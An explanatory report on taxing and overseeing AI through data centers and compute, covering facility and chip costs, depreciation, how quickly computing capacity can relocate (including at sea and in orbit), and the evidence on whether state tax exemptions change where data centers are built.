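# Data centers and compute as a fixed base for taxing and overseeing AI

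## What are data centers made of, and why would governments want a tax base that cannot move?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips, which companies keep in data centers, buildings that house computers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. People in the industry call the chips' capacity compute. Companies use it for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Some legislators and researchers have proposed taxing AI through its data centers, and others have proposed overseeing it through them. Both ideas depend on a data center being fixed to a particular site and connected to a particular power line, while most of what makes AI valuable is in files and contracts, which are easier to move.

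Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from taxes on wages. If AI does work that people are now paid to do, total wages may shrink, and the companies that earn the profits may report them in whichever country suits them. Companies can also move their software to another country, but they can't move a data center. The argument is that a government worried about its revenue might therefore do well to tax the building, the machines inside it or the electricity it uses.

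A tax base is whatever a government charges a tax on. If a county levies 1 percent a year on buildings worth $500 million, the base is $500 million and the county collects $5 million. If the county loses half of that base, it must double the rate or collect half as much.

### How much revenue rests on wages

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) puts labor's share of US federal tax revenue at about three quarters. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of the total. The individual income tax brings in another 49 percent, about a fifth of it from business and investment income. The other four fifths, some 39 points, comes mostly from wages and retirement income. Adding those 39 points to the 36 from payroll taxes gives 75, so the three-quarters figure counts tax on pensions as tax on labor. That is reasonable, since a pension is largely deferred pay, but a retiree's pension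 does not shrink when an AI system takes over someone's job. The share of revenue exposed to automation is therefore somewhat smaller than three quarters, at least at first.

Even so, a 10 percent fall in labor tax receipts would cost the federal government about 7.5 percent of its revenue if nothing replaced them. Some of the lost wages would become profit, which the government also taxes. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, doubts that this would fill the gap, because current US law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. The economy could therefore grow while the tax base shrinks. Ramzanali also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that how far and how fast AI will erode wages is uncertain.

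The three-quarters figure does not apply to other levels of government or to other countries. Many advanced countries raise large sums from value-added taxes on consumption, which the United States lacks. The largest single source of revenue for American states and localities is the property tax, according to Walczak (2025), *State Taxation of Data Centers*, a report from the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. Counties that host data centers have therefore long relied on taxing things that cannot move.

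### What can leave

Suppose a company trains a model in Texas. Its engineers can copy the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to Ireland or Singapore like any other large file. The company can assign its patents and other intellectual property to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary then charges the company's other branches for using them, and the amount it charges, called the transfer price, helps determine which country can tax the profit. The company's customers may be in Japan, and its shareholders may live anywhere.

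Companies can report profits in a different country from their data centers, which already makes the industry hard to analyze. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that most estimates place roughly half of the world's data center capacity in the United States. The three Bank of Italy economists could not establish how that capacity translates into the revenues and profits that US subsidiaries report, partly because of transfer pricing.

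### What stays, and what it costs

A large AI campus can cover hundreds or thousands of acres and draw hundreds of megawatts of power, sometimes a gigawatt, which is about the output of a nuclear power plant. The racks that hold the chips are so heavy that builders stand them on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older data centers (Fortune, 2026). Carpinelli and colleagues price a current Nvidia rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at about $3 million, and it takes up less than one square meter of floor.

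A data center campus is a large, immovable shell filled with dense, portable equipment, and most of the money goes on the equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permit records, estimates in its *Methodology* that a campus costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and network equipment, and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, puts the figure at $50 to $60 billion.

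Estimates of the equipment's share differ too. Bernstein's figures imply a little under 60 percent and Epoch AI's about 68 percent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Bank of America figure of about 80 percent. The estimates vary partly because analysts count different things. Carpinelli and colleagues leave out dedicated power plants, while Bernstein includes generators and turbines.

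The table below takes each part's share from the estimates that report that part separately, so the shares do not add up to 100 percent. The last column starts from Walczak's basic division between land, which cannot move, and machinery, which can. The finer gradings are inferences from how builders install each part.

| Part | Share of building cost | Useful life | Can the owner move or resell it? |
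|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3% in Carpinelli and colleagues; about 1% in Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Does not wear out | Cannot move; can be sold in place |
| Building shell | 5% in Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 20 years in Walczak; 15 in Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Cannot move; can be sold or let in place |
| Grid connection and electrical systems | 12% in Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 20 years in Walczak; 15 in Phillips-Robins and colleagues | The connection stays; some equipment can come out, though makers build large transformers to order |
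| On-site generators and turbines | About 6% in Bernstein's estimate | 15 years for power equipment in Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Partly; some generators are mobile units |
| Cooling | 8% in Carpinelli and colleagues; about 4% in Bernstein's estimate | Over 20 years in Walczak; 15 in Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Mostly stays, because builders fit it to the site |
| Chips and servers | 67% for the whole rack in Carpinelli and colleagues; 39% for GPUs alone in Bernstein's estimate | About 3 years for AI equipment in Walczak; 4 in Phillips-Robins and colleagues; 5 to 6 in company accounts | Yes; racks fit on a truck, and older chips can do less demanding work |
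| Network equipment | About 13% in Bernstein's estimate | Similar to servers | Switches and indoor cabling can move; buried fiber stays |

Land, the textbook example of something a government can tax without driving it away, makes up 1 to 3 percent of the total cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that land for a 100-megawatt site costs $61 million, based on an average price of $244,000 an acre and a generous plot of 250 acres. They add that land with access to power costs much more, because the price includes the value of the power supply.

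The least settled figure is how long the chips last. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. The largest cloud and AI companies, known as hyperscalers, use five or six years. In January 2025, Amazon went from six years to five for some of its servers and network gear, citing the faster pace of technology (Clapham, 2025, *Amazon's AI Reality Check*). An April article in Fortune (2026) reported the argument that even five years is too long, because a chip's economic life ends once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the cost of the money tied up in it. Steel mills and rail tracks, by comparison, depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

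Carpinelli and colleagues are less worried, because owners can move older chips to lighter tasks. At the rental prices that cloud companies quoted in October 2025, a fully used rack brought in more in a year than the $4.5 million it cost to install, including buildings. Both positions can be right, since a chip may stop being used for frontier training after three years and still earn money for several more. Revenue from a tax on the equipment's value depends on how fast its price falls, and on any of these estimates the equipment loses most of its value within about six years.

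Short lives make the movable part weigh more than its purchase price suggests. If an asset costs *P*, lasts *n* years, and investors require a yearly return of *r*, the owner must earn

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

every year to get the money back with that return. At 6 percent, roughly what Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for big technology companies after inflation, the multiplier on *P* is 0.37 for an asset that lasts three years, 0.24 for five years and 0.09 for twenty. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility. Applied to the $26 billion and the $12 billion above, those multipliers give about $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. The fixed part is a third of the purchase price but only about a fifth of the yearly capital cost. The result is sensitive to chip life: Epoch AI's total yearly cost for the site, running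 costs included, is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Normal return, rent and who bears a tax

The *r* in that formula is the normal return, the minimum return an investor must expect in order to invest. Someone who could earn 6 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk will not put $100 million into a building unless they expect it to yield at least about $6 million a year after wear and tear.

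Economic rent, which has little to do with the rent a tenant pays, is income above what it takes to bring an asset or activity into use. Suppose a farmer would work a field for $200 an acre. A power company runs a high-voltage line past it, and a data center developer now offers $5,000 an acre a year. The field was there anyway and its owner did nothing, so the extra $4,800 is rent. A government could tax away most of it and the owner would still let the developer have the field. If the government taxed the building's $6 million instead, the next investor might not build. This is why economists like taxes on rent. Korinek and Lockwood, who oppose taxing compute for now, list undeveloped land and monopoly profits in AI among the rents worth taxing.

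Whether a data center tax falls on rent or on the normal return also affects its incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the payment. For example, a state might charge an operator $10 million a year. If the operator raises prices so that customers elsewhere pay $7 million of that, and the other $3 million comes out of its profits, customers bear 70 percent of the tax. If competitors in untaxed states keep the operator from raising prices, it may offer less for land on its next project in the taxing state, and local landowners will bear part of the tax.

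### Built, and not yet built

A tax base can be fixed in place from the start or become fixed only once it is built. A copper mine has to open where the ore is, while the owner of a planned data center can choose another county or country. Once the owner has poured the concrete and connected the power, the data center is about as stuck as the mine. The money spent on it is a sunk investment, which the owner cannot recover at full value, but the owner can still build the next data center elsewhere.

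A tax on existing data centers can therefore have very different effects from a tax on future ones, even when the law doesn't distinguish between them. Walczak assumes that the investment will happen somewhere and that many workable locations are competing for it. This looks right for a US state, since a developer who dislikes Ohio's taxes can look at Indiana. A developer who wants to avoid US taxes altogether has fewer options, at least for the largest projects, because few countries' electricity systems can carry the load. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but around 25 percent of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

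Even after a data center is built, its owner has to decide every few years whether to fill the racks with new chips or put that money into another site. Walczak estimates that the owner of a $5 billion site can easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. Tenants have a similar choice when their leases end. The rating agency Moody's reported in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but that AI is pushing them toward shorter terms that match the life of the computing equipment, with options to renew. When such a lease ends, the county can still tax the building, but the building's value depends on whether anyone wants to fill it again. How quickly computing capacity can relocate depends as much on power connections and construction times as on taxes.

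### Revenue and oversight are separate claims

The same immobility also interests people who care more about controlling AI than taxing it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect compute to be one of the most important levers countries have over AI, and overseeing AI through its chips and data centers is called compute governance. Taxation and oversight have different requirements, though. A tax on data centers requires value that stays in place and owners who cannot easily pass the tax on to someone else, but the tax collector does not need to know what software is running. Oversight requires the activity that matters to happen at sites the government can find and examine, whether or not those sites pay tax.

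A data center can become less useful for taxation while remaining useful for oversight, or the reverse. If a company puts its next generation of chips in another country, the county loses much of its tax base, but inspectors can still examine whatever keeps running in the old building. If someone copies the model weights to a server abroad, the county collects the same tax, but the building that inspectors monitor no longer holds the only copy.

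## How quickly can AI computing capacity move elsewhere?

A company that wants less of its computing in one state can ship the chips out, send the work over the network to another site, build its next data center elsewhere, or build at sea or in orbit, outside any state's territory. Sending work over the network can take minutes, while a new data center takes two years or more. Computing in orbit is still limited to single satellites.

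### Shipping the chips

Shipping a rack costs very little compared with its value of about $3 million. The larger cost is the revenue lost while the rack is switched off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the owner needs two months to remove the racks, move them and get them working again, it loses close to $400 million in revenue. It saves little besides electricity, which they estimate at under 10 percent of revenue. In their model, the usual state tax breaks are worth $338 million over the site's whole life, so only a heavy tax would make it worthwhile to truck working chips out of a state.

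As the chips age, their monthly revenue may drop to tens of millions of dollars, so the owner loses less by moving them but also earns less from them afterward. The owner needs a building with spare power, and anyone who has spare power would usually rather use it for new chips. U.S. law also limits where chips can go, restricting exports of the most advanced ones to China.

Chips on order are much easier to redirect than installed ones. Builders usually take delivery at the end of construction, so a company can send an order to a different site without switching anything off.

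### Sending the work over the network

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy that to a new site in about 13 minutes, and the new site can then answer requests in place of the old one. Customers would pay about the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 to rent the previous generation of Nvidia chips, and found that prices in most of the countries they studied were within 10 percent of each other. Prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher. These prices are for inference only.

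Moving AI work to another site requires unused chips there, and their availability is the main limit when demand is high. A company can save a training run and resume it elsewhere, but only if a cluster of similar size is idle.

Latency, the delay before a response arrives, limits how far some services can be from their users. An extra tenth of a second makes a live voice conversation worse, but not a coding task that takes an agent an hour. Data residency rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country, also keep some work from moving abroad.

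When computing work moves to another state or country, the state it leaves loses the electricity use and any taxes or fees it charges on that use, possibly within an hour. The building and the chips stay, and so does the property tax base, at least until the owner decides that half-idle servers aren't worth replacing.

### Building the next one elsewhere

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay on inequality under full automation, Trammell and Patel argue that redirecting new investment has roughly the same effect as moving old equipment, because most equipment wears out within a decade or two. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries with the same tax rate. One country raises its rate, and the investor then puts all new money into the other. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's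 capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 percent, this happens by the end of one year.

An investor starts with *K* in each country and earns interest at rate *r*. If all the interest from both countries is reinvested in the low-tax country, the total after *t* years is 2*K*(1 + *r*)^*t*. The high-tax country still has *K*, so the ratio reaches two to one when (1 + *r*)^*t* = 1.5. That takes 8.3 years at 5 percent interest. At 100 percent it takes about seven months, and the ratio is three to one by the end of the year. If the investor reinvests only the interest earned in the low-tax country, reaching two to one takes 14 years at 5 percent and exactly one year at 100 percent. The essay's figures are imprecise, but its conclusion holds under either assumption.

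Data center equipment depreciates much faster than the old capital in the example, which barely depreciates, and this strengthens the argument. A note to the essay cites research that GPUs depreciate at 30 percent a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. Suppose the investor's total capital still grows by 5 percent a year, but the equipment in the high-tax country loses 30 percent of its value each year and the investor replaces it abroad. The condition becomes ((1 + *r*) / (1 − *d*))^*t* = 1.5, where *d* is the depreciation rate. Since 1.05 / 0.70 is 1.5, the ratio reaches two to one in a single year, with an ordinary interest rate.

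The same reasoning gives the share of world computing capacity that a state keeps if new investment there stops altogether. Suppose it starts with a share *s*. Its own capacity shrinks at the rate *d* while world capacity grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years its share is

*s* × ((1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

The table shows how much of the original share is left in four cases. Depreciation of 20 percent corresponds roughly to a five-year chip life. The 50 percent growth rate is an example of a boom, not a forecast, since nobody knows the rate several years out. The last row is closer to long-lived capital such as buildings.

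| Depreciation | World growth | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 53% | 15% | 4% |
| 30% | 50% | 47% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 3% | 3% | 94% | 84% | 74% |

A state that began with 10 percent of the world's capacity would have 1.5 percent after three years in the first case and 8.4 percent in the last. Most of the difference comes from growth elsewhere. In the first case the state keeps 51 percent of its original capacity after three years, but the world total more than triples. A tax on capacity would therefore lose about half its base, while a government that hoped to influence AI through its share of the world's compute would lose most of that share.

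Investment rarely stops completely. If the state goes on attracting a share *m* of all new capacity, replacements included, its share of the total drifts toward *m*, and after *t* years it is

*m* + (*s* − *m*) × ((1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

In the boom case, a state whose share of new construction falls from 10 percent to 5 percent has 5.8 percent of world capacity after three years.

Trammell and Patel also expect capital to become more mobile once machines no longer need skilled workers nearby. Data centers are already close to that point. They give the example of American firms building in the Gulf states for the oil, not the labor. They think a general shortage of natural resources is probably a long way off, but electricity for data centers is scarce now. That scarcity is the main reason capacity moves more slowly than the formula implies.

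In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, Albrecht (2026) agrees that fast progress shortens the useful life of equipment, and suggests that obsolescence could add 20 to 30 percentage points a year to physical wear of about 5 percent. Albrecht also points out that capital can escape a tax without moving. If the return after tax falls below what savers require, they spend the money instead, and nobody builds the data center in any country.

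### How long a new site takes

Getting power to a new site takes years, and the wait varies widely between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used completed and announced projects to estimate how long a 100-megawatt AI data center takes to go from project approval to first operation. They also collected reported waits for a grid connection, mostly from the International Energy Agency.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Reported wait for a grid connection |
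|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | No figure |
| United States | 24 | 1–3 years; 3 in California; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | No figure |
| Germany | 42 | Up to 7 years |

The build times are shorter than the grid queues because they average sites that wait for a grid connection with sites that start on their own gas turbines. In the United States, the first kind takes about 30 months and the second about 18. The figures exclude finding land and getting early permits, and a site needs roughly another year after opening to reach full capacity. The estimates are based on 20 tracked U.S. projects and far fewer elsewhere, so the ranking of the countries is more reliable than the exact numbers.

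These waits delay the decline that the formula describes. If projects that a state has already approved go ahead, its share holds for about two years before it starts to fall. In the boom case, the 15 percent would come after five years instead of three.

Delays also limit how far a company will go to save tax. In the same model, a US site has a life cycle value of about $10 billion, which falls by $543 million with a one-year delay and by $353 million with a six-month delay. Losing the usual state tax breaks costs about as much as the six-month delay. A company choosing between two states should therefore take the one with power available now over one that offers tax breaks but opens seven or eight months later. The model rests on public data and many contestable assumptions, and its results for short delays are jumpy because it discounts cash flows in yearly steps. It also doesn't show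 how companies have actually responded to taxes.

New construction shifts between places over a few years. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses a commercial dataset of 5,105 existing and announced US campuses. Virginia led in 2023–2025 with around 30 new data centers a year. For 2028–2030, developers have announced an average of 155 a year in Texas, though many of these will never open. If developers built everything they have announced, US data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than three times what the consultancy McKinsey projects. The paper doesn't test why the growth is moving, but it notes that a data center needs local permits and a power contract, and that Northern Virginia has one of the longest queues in the country.

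### Which obstacles will last

The equipment shortages will probably ease, because manufacturers can expand when orders stay high. The current waits are therefore unlikely to hold capacity in place for decades. Large transformers, which change the voltage of grid power, now take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Before the pandemic the wait was one year. Large gas turbines take two to three years or longer, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. The shortage of chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, slows building everywhere, so it lowers *g* in the formula without tying computing to any particular state.

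Grid queues may last longer, because they depend on rules and power lines as well as equipment. Texas lets new power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished and cuts their output when lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Other places could copy the rule, but building lines is slow. The United States added about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016, and one major South Korean line is eight years late. On-site power is already a way around the queue, and developers expect to use it at about 30 percent of planned US data centers. However, most operators treat it as temporary until they get a grid connection, and it is hard to scale to the largest campuses.

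While power is short, data center owners have a strong reason to put new chips in their existing buildings. The chips need a working power connection, and a company that gives one up may wait years for another. A state with many connected sites can therefore expect to keep much of the replacement spending for now, even though the chips could go anywhere. This advantage weakens as connections become easier to get elsewhere.

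Distance will always add latency, but that ties only some services to a location. The planned US sites in the dataset are in census tracts about one-fifth as densely populated as tracts without data centers, so developers evidently think much of the work can run far from its users. Data residency rules restrict only work that uses the protected data, and the government can repeal them. A long lease commits a tenant to a site until it expires, and new leases are getting shorter.

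War can erase a location's cost advantage. In March 2026 Iran's state news agency claimed that the country's military had targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain. In the Carnegie model, the United Arab Emirates is worth about 3.5 percent more than the United States as a location in peacetime, but 7.8 percent less in a long regional war that causes a one-year delay and raises building and insurance costs.

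### At sea and in orbit

Trammell and Patel suggest that technology may let owners put large amounts of capital beyond any country's jurisdiction, in international waters or outer space. The floating data centers announced in 2026 are mostly plans. Chernicoff's *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (2026) describes proposals from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts, by groups that include Samsung Heavy Industries and the Singapore shipbuilder Seatrium. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* describes a vessel that uses wave motion to propel itself and generate its electricity. The push to build at sea comes partly from residents' objections to the power and water that data centers use on land (TechSpot, *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters*, 2026).

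Several of these designs would stay well within a state's jurisdiction. A consortium led by the Japanese shipping company NYK wants to moor its data centers at existing port quays because access, telecommunications and independent power are still serious problems farther offshore, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). A port government could tax such a barge like anything else in its harbor, but the owner could tow the whole data center to another country if a quay there had the power and cables for it.

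Orbital data centers have more funding. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of satellites, licensed Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites under the name Starmind. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes the aim as avoiding the physical and regulatory limits on data centers on the ground. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it expects to start deploying the satellites "as early as 2028" and to use them for work such as inference, but warned that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable. The license requires only one satellite by November 2033.

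Other companies are at a similar stage. The startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip used in data centers on the ground, into orbit in November 2025 and ran a language model on it the next month, The Next Web reported. Its next satellite is meant to have 200 kilowatts of power, so 500 of them would match one 100-megawatt site. Google has booked a launch with Blue Origin for its Project Suncatcher satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

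Launches and cost are the main limits on moving AI computing into orbit. *Starmind* (Canales 2026) reviews four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as on the ground. SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the rocket SpaceX plans to use, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, those 145 launches could carry at most about 7 gigawatts a year, and SpaceX also needs some of them for its internet satellites. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, but used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC to refuse SpaceX's license.

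Even on the lowest of those estimates, taxes and other charges would have to raise the cost of computing on the ground by about half before orbit became cheaper. Governments would still have some control over the satellites. SpaceX needed American permission to launch them, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Ships on the high seas are similarly under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag they fly, and many owners choose a flag for its low taxes. Satellite operators have less choice of country for now, because SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023.

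## Do taxes, tax breaks and bans change where data centers are built?

If new investment in a state stops, the state can lose most of its share of the world's computing capacity within a few years. But taxes rarely stop investment, and it is hard to establish how much investment they push away. Most of the evidence comes from the tax breaks that American states use to attract data centers.

The usual tax break for data centers is an exemption from sales tax. A company that buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax owes $60 million in tax, or nothing with the exemption. It saves again each time it replaces the servers.

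The but-for share is the portion of investment that would not have come without a given tax break. If ten equally large data centers claim an exemption and seven of them would have come anyway, the but-for share is 30 percent. Researchers can't observe this share directly because a state can't both have and lack an exemption in the same years. Executives know why they chose a site, but their answers aren't neutral because they want the exemption to continue. Comparing investment before and after an exemption doesn't settle the question either, because legislators often pass exemptions when developers are already interested, and the exemption then appears to have caused the boom that follows.

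### Where the 90 percent figure came from

The highest estimate comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Economists at the University of Virginia produced it for *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). They estimated that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, and that this was 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They then looked up 21 percent on a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country, rather than observing companies choose between Virginia and other states. On that scale, a break that large induces up to 90 percent of the activity.

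The answer depends heavily on which costs the $400 million saving is compared with. If it is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs are about $1.9 billion. But Virginia's sales tax is 5 to 6 percent in most of the state, so companies that saved $400 million must have bought roughly $7 billion of equipment. The operating costs therefore seem to leave out most of that equipment. Including it would reduce the saving to under 5 percent of costs and put it lower on Bartik's scale.

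JLARC qualified its 90 percent figure with "up to," noted that its method considered no location factor except cost, and warned that it had too little information to estimate the exemption's benefits accurately. It also found that data centers using the exemption accounted for 72 percent of the investment, so the other 28 percent apparently came without it. Investment jumped after legislators widened the exemption, but cloud computing was also growing fast in those years.

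Others later used Virginia's 90 percent figure with less regard for its caveats. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Hardee, Hill and Shepherd, 2022), written for Georgia's state auditors, assessed that state's exemption. So few companies had used the exemption that the state could not publish their tax data without breaching confidentiality rules. The researchers therefore assumed that Virginia's 90 percent applied to Georgia too. They added that this fitted what industry contacts had told them, which was that an incentive may not "seal the deal" but the lack of one can "kill the deal."

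### Georgia's second estimate

Three years later, the same University of Georgia institute had better data and estimated 30 percent. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) relied on state records for 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and on a commercial database of every US data center that was running, under construction or announced.

The researchers used a fixed effects regression, which compares places with themselves over time, so anything that never changes about a place, such as its distance from the coast, drops out. They also controlled for factors that vary over time, including electricity prices, the availability of labor, and wages in data processing. They concluded that 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia was due to the exemption and that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway.

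This is a better design than reading a number off a scale, but it is hard to check because Justice and Shepherd published no coefficients or margin of error. They measured activity by employment, which they estimated by multiplying floor space by a staffing ratio. In effect the regression tracks floor space, while most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips. The method also can't control for advantages that grow over time. Georgia passed its exemption in 2018, shortly before the Atlanta market began growing quickly, and if that growth would have happened anyway, the 30 percent estimate is too high.

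Competition between states could bias the estimate the other way. Justice and Shepherd report that between 37 and 42 states now have a data center incentive, and that a third of states loosened the requirements to qualify between 2012 and 2016. When all its neighbors offer the same break, a state gains little by adding one but could lose a lot by being the only one to drop it.

### Ordinary incentives tip fewer decisions

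*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of tax breaks and grants to firms of all kinds. Typical incentives probably change the location decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them. Bartik thought many of the studies overestimated this share. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, Bartik sorted the studies by whether they probably overestimated the effect, probably underestimated it, or had no obvious bias.

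The 90 percent figure is based on Bartik's own scale and doesn't strictly contradict this range, because a full sales tax exemption for a business that spends most of its money on equipment is much larger than a typical incentive. The figure extrapolates from typical incentives, and nobody has tested whether the scale holds for incentives this large.

### Converting the shares into responses

An elasticity gives the percentage by which construction falls for each 1 percent rise in cost. Suppose that losing the exemption raises a project's cost by 7 percent, about the combined state and local sales tax rate in much of Georgia. Then:

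- a 30 percent loss of construction implies an elasticity of 0.30 / 0.07, or about 4;
- a 90 percent loss implies 0.90 / 0.07, or about 13.

The 7 percent is a rough assumption, because sales tax applies to equipment and materials but not to land or labor. If only equipment is taxable and it makes up two thirds of the cost, the increase is closer to 5 percent and the elasticities become 6 and 18. With JLARC's operating cost figures, where the exemption was worth 21 percent, the 90 percent loss implies an elasticity of about 4. Elasticities from different studies are comparable only if they use the same measure of cost.

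Dividing one percentage by another also works badly for large changes. If every 1 percent rise in cost removes the same proportion of the remaining construction, the elasticity *e* is about 5 for the 30 percent loss (1.07^−*e* = 0.7) and about 34 for the 90 percent loss (1.07^−*e* = 0.1). With an elasticity of 34, a state whose costs were 1 percent above its rivals' would lose 29 percent of its construction. That is hard to believe, because electricity prices, building costs and waiting times vary between states by far more than the equivalent of 1 percent, and developers still build in many of them.

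The but-for share also determines how much a state would gain by repealing its exemption. In fiscal 2025 Georgia exempted an estimated $474.2 million of state sales tax. Justice and Shepherd calculated that the construction and operations due to the exemption brought in $41.5 million of other state taxes, using their 30 percent share. If the exemption were responsible for all data center activity, the same calculation would give about $138 million. With a but-for share of *b*, repeal would therefore bring the state, in millions of dollars,

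474.2 × (1 − *b*) − 138 × *b*

| But-for share | Sales tax collected after repeal | Other state taxes lost | Net gain from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (bottom of Bartik's range) | $465 million | $3 million | $462 million |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | $356 million | $35 million | $321 million |
| 30% (Justice and Shepherd) | $332 million | $42 million | $290 million |
| 90% (Hardee and colleagues, from JLARC) | $47 million | $125 million | −$77 million |

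Georgia's treasury would gain from repealing the exemption if less than 77 percent of the exempted purchases left the state. This calculation leaves out local property taxes and assumes that companies could redirect a year's exempted purchases all at once. Purchases for existing sites would probably stay longer.

All these figures describe one state acting alone. If Georgia loses a data center to South Carolina or Alabama, the United States still has it. Giroud and Rauh, in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, used census records of companies that operate in several states. They found that when a state raised its corporate tax, about half of the lost activity moved to other states, and the response was strongest in industries that can locate anywhere. An elasticity of 4 or 13 between states is therefore an upper limit on the response to a uniform national tax, which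 would probably be much smaller. None of the but-for studies measures how many data centers would leave the country.

### Power narrows the list, then taxes matter

According to Justice and Shepherd, companies choosing a site first rule out places prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes, then look at existing infrastructure and, above all, the cost and availability of electricity. They usually consider tax incentives only in the last phase, when they have a short list. If that is right, a tax can have little influence on which regions get data centers but a lot on which of two similar counties gets one.

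Virginia and Georgia have both tried to use their tax exemptions to steer data centers toward poorer or more rural areas, with little success. Virginia cut its job requirement from 50 to 25 for distressed areas, but by 2019 only one data center using the exemption, Microsoft's in Mecklenburg County, was in one. Georgia requires $25 million of investment and five jobs in its smallest counties, compared with $250 million and 25 jobs in its largest, but most of its data centers are still around Atlanta. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts judged the exemption's success in placing data centers within the state "mixed" in its *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025).

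Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, offer the broadest evidence that power and land matter most in choosing sites. They dated the openings of about 770 US facilities and separated hyperscale facilities from those of colocation companies such as Equinix, which rent space to others. State incentives were worth about 2 percent of construction spending in the typical hyperscale county, compared with 62 percent in the typical colocation county. They interpret this as consistent with power and fiber-optic connections deciding where hyperscale sites go, and with taxes possibly mattering more for colocation.

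*New evidence on data center employment effects*, a shorter Brookings brief on the same research, makes the stronger claim that power, land and fiber drive hyperscale location decisions, "not tax breaks." The numbers don't support that much confidence. Bahar and Wright call the calculation an accounting benchmark, not a but-for estimate of what would have been built without the incentives. They took the yearly cost of incentives in ten states that publish it, spread each state's total over the counties in their sample, and divided by construction spending at $1,500 per square foot. Their sample leaves out established hubs such as Northern Virginia, where companies use most of Virginia's exemption. If they assigned all of Virginia's $732 million to the remaining counties, they overstated incentives there.

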